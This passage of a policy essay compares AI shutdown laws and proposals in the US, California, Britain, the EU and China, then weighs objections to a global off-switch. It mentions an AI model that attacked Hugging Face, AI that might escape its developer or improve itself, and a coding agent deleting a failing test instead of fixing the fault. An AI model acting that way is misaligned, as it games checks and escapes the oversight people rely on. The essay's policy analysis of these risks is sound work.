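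On either reading, the bill does not cover a company that sells nothing. A developer with rich investors could train a superintelligence in private without having $500 million in revenue. The Department of Homeland Security might extend the definition to such a company, since the bill requires it to consider firms whose work could advance AI's national security capabilities, but a court might object that the department cannot drop tests that Congress wrote.

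A 2025 California law, SB 53, already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are due every three months by default, which is longer than the trouble at OpenAI lasted.

### A downloaded open-weight model

The bill does not say whether a developer's duty extends to copies of its model on other people's computers.

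The bill could mean that a company must be able to shut down its technology wherever it runs. No developer could do that for downloaded weights, so this would in effect ban large companies from publishing the weights of their most expensive models. Alternatively, the duty could cover only the copies a company operates itself. Publication would then remain legal, but the kill switch would leave most copies running. The second reading seems more likely, because Congress would probably have mentioned a ban on open-weight models if it had intended one. The bill tells the department to consider how developers make weights available, so the department could take a position in its rules.

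It is also unclear whether publishing weights makes a developer a covered company. A download page is not a programmatic interface or a hosted service, though the government might call it a "similar mechanism". The developer would still need $500 million in revenue from the technology, which is hard to earn from something people can download for free.

A cloud company that ran an open-weight model for paying customers could meet all three tests even if it had not developed the model, so the bill would cover some copies in large commercial data centres. It would not cover a firm that runs a copy for its own use, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when it investigated the attack, or a criminal with a few chips. It would also usually not apply to a copy run abroad by a foreign company.

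### Other bills in Congress

On 19 November, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, and give the federal government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". This condition, unlike the one in Lieu and Moran's bill, could allow officials to act before an incident, but the outline's summary does not specify how much evidence of danger they would need.

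The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is mainly about oversight. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. A summary Trahan published in November describes a version that would instead let states keep stricter laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he planned to release a separate bill on safety testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

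Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced legislation to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to Frazier and Lisa Klaassen in Lawfare. It is the only one of these proposals aimed at stopping an industry rather than a particular model.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, the California Legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, two years before Lieu and Moran introduced theirs. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown included stopping training, which matters if Yampolskiy is right that a model could become dangerous before anyone releases it. It also included all copies that the developer controlled, so developers that published weights would not have had to shut down copies beyond their control. Governor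 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost.

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's attacks, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order called for recommendations on how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. The recommendations were due on 16 November and appeared two days later.

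The recommendations summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Unlike Lieu and Moran's bill, this cap would restrict development inside a company.

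Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use its shutdown power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to show that they could shut down their large models, and disclose how much compute they used to automate AI development. They would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident. The existing law, reproduced by CounselStack, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

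Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. Newsom's panel therefore suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies.

None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A California order could reach far beyond the state, because some of the largest AI companies are based there. But Congress could override it, and a company could move its work elsewhere.

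### Why the British government refused

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones argued that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect an out-of-control system, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel later backed a similar proposal in the Commons, according to hronika.info's *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026). Antipov (2026) reported in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ* that the proposed amendment would have let the government shut down an entire data centre as a last resort.

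The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). Its main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or was developed abroad (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

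This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but it does little to justify having no switch. If a rogue AI were running in a data centre in Slough, the power to close that building would be useful whatever was happening in California. Every other country could also use the government's reasoning to do nothing, leaving none able to contribute to a coordinated shutdown.

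A second reason emerged in December, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models. He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). A country that depends on foreign models has less bargaining power than one that hosts their developers. But the concern about losing access applies more to rules about which models companies may sell than to a power the government would use only in an emergency.

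### Rules already in force in the EU and China

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, equal to 30 days of the maximum daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

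Such a recall takes a product off the European market but need not stop the model from running elsewhere. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Article 14 requires that systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment have a "stop" button or something similar that lets human overseers interrupt them. EU lawmakers moved in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

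China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Providers must also stop generating illegal content when they discover it. The measures were written for public chatbots and do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The EU and China therefore both have some power over AI products but leave much of what happens inside a developer unregulated.

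### Who decides, what stops and when

Frazier and Klaassen object that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. The table shows how far the main measures address this objection.

| Measure | Who decides | What they can stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered company's AI system | After a covered incident |
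| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Federal government | Dangerous frontier models | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| California's recommendations | State officials | A dangerous model | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| British amendment (rejected) | Government | AI systems, or a whole data centre | As a last resort |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | When "necessary and appropriate" |
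| China's interim measures (in force) | Regulators | A public AI service | A serious or uncorrected violation |

The AI Kill Switch Act answers the objection best. It names the official who decides, lists the available actions and gives the company a way to appeal. It is weakest on when officials may act. Read literally, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Something like this probably happens every day. Officials could therefore find grounds for an order against almost any frontier model, and only the requirement that the order be proportionate would restrain them.

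The same condition is also too strict, because the Secretary may act only after an incident has occurred. Convincing evidence that a model was about to escape would not be enough unless the model had already done something on the list. A better rule would require more serious harm or threats, but let officials act on strong evidence before the harm occurred.

The other proposals rely on words such as "emergency" and "danger", which officials would have to interpret under pressure. Bureau of AI recommends deciding in advance which observable events would justify each step, and testing whether the shutdown works and what else it would disrupt. Lawmakers have reason to leave officials some discretion because they cannot foresee every kind of incident. But the June export order shows what can happen when the only available power was written for another purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act would add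 a new power without removing that one.

### The distance from a global off-switch

If all these measures became law, the world would have better kill switches and more incident reports, but it still could not carry out a halt. The four abilities the AI Kill Switch Act requires all concern a finished model and its users, and none would stop a training run. An order would also apply only to the company whose system caused the incident, so to stop five companies the Secretary would need a covered incident at each.

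ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* says that governments have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once if a regulator learns of an imminent emergency. The campaign group also proposes an international switch that world leaders could use together. Its US director, Connor Leahy, supports Lieu and Moran's bill as a great step in the right direction but said that the risk of extinction would need more work.

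National laws could still supply parts of a global switch. A treaty would need companies that can stop their systems on command, officials with the authority to give the order, and courts that know how to review it. The United States could put all of these in place alone. If China did the same and both countries extended their laws to training, they would have much of the legal authority that MIRI's draft treaty requires. They would still need a way to check each other's data centres, which none of the bills provides.

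Britain has proposed a more modest international agreement. On 30 November 2026, in a speech that the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

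The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two countries that matter most. Any system of verification would also have to start with disclosure and independent checks. But Burnham's list does not include a register of chips or a power to order a halt, and countries could accept the principle of human control without agreeing on what to do when somebody loses it. Britain's refusal to create a shutdown power at home may also make it harder to persuade other countries to accept one.

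## Arguments that a global off-switch is unnecessary, unworkable or dangerous

When the British government refused to create a national shutdown power, it argued that other countries would carry on regardless. Some critics of a global off-switch similarly object that rival states would cheat or refuse to join. Others think there are better ways to deal with the danger, or fear what governments would do with so much power. Many of these critics accept that AI could do great harm, so proving that superintelligence is dangerous would not resolve their objections.

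### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts of extinction can guide policy, and they expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

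Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow to trust AI with important decisions. A system that took orders too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it large ones. People would therefore have time to monitor AI systems, restrict what they can access and install circuit breakers. On this view, the way to keep control is to avoid giving AI much power.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. Examples include finding and fixing flaws in hospital software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. A halt would be an extreme form of this. They argue that if a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could affect everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In a 2026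 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions and leave an unprepared society exposed.

But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the follow-up that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. An AI that escaped from its developer would not have to wait either. No customer had adopted the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

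### How the predictions stand in late 2026

Their prediction of slow adoption has held up fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function around the start of the year, and that only 2% of those firms had cut jobs as a result. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

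Adoption has since accelerated. Among American firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October, according to official figures charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). That is a fast rise, but the survey counts a firm that used AI once in the past two weeks the same as one that depends on it.

Another of their predictions still holds but is close to failing. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in a regular contest. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely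 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, though it compared the systems with human forecasts from 2024.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if adoption stays slow, that would not mean AI will remain a normal technology, because its effects may be gradual only at first. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes where AI is heading from how fast it is getting there. Figures on how many firms use AI are evidence about speed, but they are weak evidence of what a company's best unreleased model can do.

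In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. He does not think such a break is close. When Anthropic published its estimate of how much research Claude leads, he replied that people would still do the work that is hard to specify, and that this keeps them in control. But he accepted that a fully automated loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could end that control. He thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting compute.

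This brings Narayanan closer to supporters of an off-switch than the 2025 essay suggests. That essay also advises governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. A register of chips and trained inspectors would help them do that without stopping anyone from publishing an open-weight model. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether warning will come early enough. Narayanan expects people to see a dangerous loop coming and regulate it, whereas MIRI fears that by then it will be too late to build the means of enforcement.

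### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries about superintelligence more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he is also wary of giving governments more power. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air, and for keeping them decentralised. These technologies would also help against human criminals and natural diseases, and work on them could start without a treaty.

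MIRI replies that some attacks cost far less than defending against them. A virus spreads by itself, so infecting a billion people need not cost an attacker much more than infecting a thousand, whereas the cost of defence rises with the number of people to protect. At $10 a dose, one vaccination for everyone on Earth would cost $80 billion, and people would need it before the virus reached them. Defenders also have to anticipate the attack, which is especially hard if the attacker is better at science.

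Defence might require more advanced AI. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), called this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he added that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. It is a good argument against one country stopping alone, since its rivals would keep improving their attacks, but it is weaker against a worldwide halt, which would hold back the attackers' models too. Defenders could use the time to fix software with existing models.

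Buterin, a leading advocate of defence, would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that this was not enough, he would support "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware", as quoted by Bitcoinist. The chips in the most powerful machines would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. By withholding their signatures, those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

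### Whether rivals would cheat or refuse

A government that believes superintelligence will obey whoever builds it has a strong reason to keep developing it while others stop. In September 2026, Trump told other leaders at the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). A president who sees AI as a race to win is unlikely to propose stopping it, although Trump was proposing "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he was not necessarily rejecting limits on machines that surpass humans.

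If MIRI is right, nobody can win that race, and a government that agreed with MIRI would gain nothing by secretly building a superintelligence. A halt would then require much less trust between governments. But every government capable of building one would have to be convinced, and any that was not could still be tempted to cheat. Three older treaties give some idea of how well inspection can deal with cheating.

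President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and by 2025 only nine countries had nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy counts their spread as a failure, but it was much slower than Kennedy feared. Security guarantees from allies probably helped to slow it, along with the treaty.

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared, but they learned the extent of its secret nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

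Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive checks on their weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Every country has joined. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, much as MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the sale of AI chips. Richer countries also helped poorer ones pay for phasing them out.

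Someone violated this ban too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Scientists could detect the violation because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, where instruments in other countries can measure it. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes that worked nearly as well. Narrow AI would be a much less complete substitute for general systems.

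**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate it but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats.

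### Where AI is easier or harder to check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which bomb-makers need and find very hard to obtain. They note that the methods for building AI are widely known, and they expect a capable state to match the leading models within months. Scher and colleagues reply that chips are the equivalent, because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them.

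Chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material in some ways and harder in others. A person could carry in a bag the eight kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb, while a frontier data centre is much harder to hide. But the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with uranium, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to break the rules.

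Research on algorithms is the part of AI most like biology, because a small team can do it almost unnoticed. A ban on it without strong verification could fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did.

Inspectors do not need to find a secret project at once, so long as they find it before it succeeds. If they have a probability d of finding it each year, and the years are independent, then over T years:

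probability of finding it = 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

If inspectors had a 30% chance each year of finding a secret project, they would have a 97% chance of catching one that took ten years, but only a 30% chance of catching one that took a single year. A treaty that forces cheats to work slowly on a few hidden chips could therefore succeed with mediocre inspectors. But if a few hidden chips were enough to build something dangerous within a year, even good inspectors would often be too late.

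The precedents suggest that a halt is possible but that some cheating would occur. Cheating would be a bigger problem for AI than for ozone, where a few years of it did limited damage, because a single secret superintelligence could be fatal if MIRI is right about the danger.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that requires less trust. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

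A rival state might begin by spying on an AI project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its data centres' power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the buildings. Each state would rely on its own spies, hackers and missiles, which the United States and China already have, so none would have to believe another's promises or admit its inspectors.

Sabotage delayed the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes but did not end them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. AI developers could respond to sabotage by moving their work underground or spreading it over many sites.

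Deterrence also requires both sides to recognise what would trigger sabotage. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a rival's AI progress is gradual and partly hidden in its software. A state might therefore attack too late to stop a superintelligence, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary product. If the victim could not tell whether the attack was meant to slow its AI or prepare for an invasion, it might retaliate against more than data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states reduce these risks by agreeing in advance which responses to expect and by building data centres away from cities.

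MIRI's draft treaty also risks war, since it allows members to bomb a forbidden project. But it would define the forbidden activity in advance and let inspectors check before anyone attacked. Sabotage is therefore more useful as a backup to a treaty than as a replacement for one, though sabotage may be the only option if the United States and China cannot agree on anything else.

### Who would hold the switch

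A body that could stop AI everywhere would have power over much of the world's economy, science and military planning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such power to grow. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, governments would first restrict the largest models, then open-weight ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. People would then call for similar controls on the next dangerous technology. The US government has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a worrying example of government control.

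They also cite a case where restrictions on software went too far. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions stayed in place, they would have weakened ordinary people's security. The case is a fair warning that officials can misjudge which software is dangerous, though nobody had argued that encryption might cause human extinction.

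Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the present path. If development continues, a government or company could build an obedient superintelligence and use it for surveillance, propaganda and repression without needing soldiers or officials to cooperate. The holder of an off-switch could stop other people's AI, which is dangerous, but much less dangerous than sole control of a superintelligence.

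This reply is persuasive if the alternative is a race to superintelligence, but less so if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the treaty would then have concentrated power for no benefit. Requiring the United States and China to agree prevents either from using the treaty against the other, but it does not protect anyone else if the two act together, for example by exempting their own military projects.

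Buterin's design deals with exemptions better. The weekly signatures would be valid for every chip or for none, so the signing bodies could not keep their own machines running while switching off everyone else's. But they also could not spare hospitals whose AI ran on the same kind of hardware.

Another danger is that a false alarm could trigger the off-switch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Emergencies serious enough to justify a global shutdown should be rare, so many of the alarms from even a good warning system would be false. If there is a 1% chance of a real emergency each year, and the system detects 95% of real ones but raises a false alarm in 5% of other years, about 84% of its alarms would be false.

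chance that an alarm is real = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%

About five in six alarms would be false. If governments acted only when two independent systems of this quality agreed, about 78% of alarms would be real, but they would miss about 10% of emergencies instead of 5%. Pausing frontier training for two weeks over a false alarm would do little harm, so governments could take that step on much weaker evidence than a wider shutdown would need.

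The switch would also attract attackers. A hostile state or criminal that stole the signing keys could threaten to shut down AI worldwide, and a simple mistake might cause the same shutdown. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries. The danger is greatest for chips that obey remote commands. Sending inspectors to data centres to order technicians to turn machines off is slower, but a hacker could not trigger that process everywhere at once.

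### What a delay would cost

Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits among the disadvantages of their treaty, along with losses to industry and financial markets. Nobody can estimate these losses well. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, but a halt would not eliminate all of that gain, because existing models would stay in use.

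Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption suggests that a halt would do little economic harm at first. If firms need decades to make good use of an invention, they could keep benefiting from the models of 2026 for years after developers stopped training new ones. The harm would grow as firms ran out of ways to make better use of those models.

Medicine is a harder case, because people die while they wait. Bostrom made this argument in a 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die of something, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. If people then died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of about 40. By that measure the operation raises the average length of life unless the chance that it kills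 everyone is above:

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This compares building a superintelligence now with never building one. Supporters of a halt mostly want to build it later, once researchers have made it safer. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrived, and that the chance of catastrophe is p now and would be q after a halt of T years. The chance that a person alive today is saved is then roughly:

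build now: 1 − p

wait T years: 0.9925ᵀ × (1 − q)

If the risk is 20% now, a ten-year halt is worthwhile for people alive today only if it reduces the risk below about 14%. A 30-year halt would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely, because more than a fifth of those people would die in the meantime. A higher risk justifies a longer halt. At a 50% risk, a ten-year halt is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to 46%.

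These figures favour building early because they are based on the assumption that a superintelligence would end almost all deaths as soon as it arrived. They also leave out medical progress during a halt, which could continue with narrow AI. Most importantly, they omit future generations, which Bostrom deliberately set aside in the 2026 paper. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted all the people who might ever live and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The case for a long halt therefore depends heavily on how much weight people give to those not yet born. Building a superintelligence also raises a question of consent, because nobody could opt out of it, whereas a patient can refuse risky surgery.

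Under many of the assumptions he tried, Bostrom found it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He thinks researchers would learn more during that pause because they could study the actual system. Governments would need some form of off-switch to make every developer pause then. But if Yampolskiy is right that a system could become uncontrollable during training, a pause before deployment would come too late.
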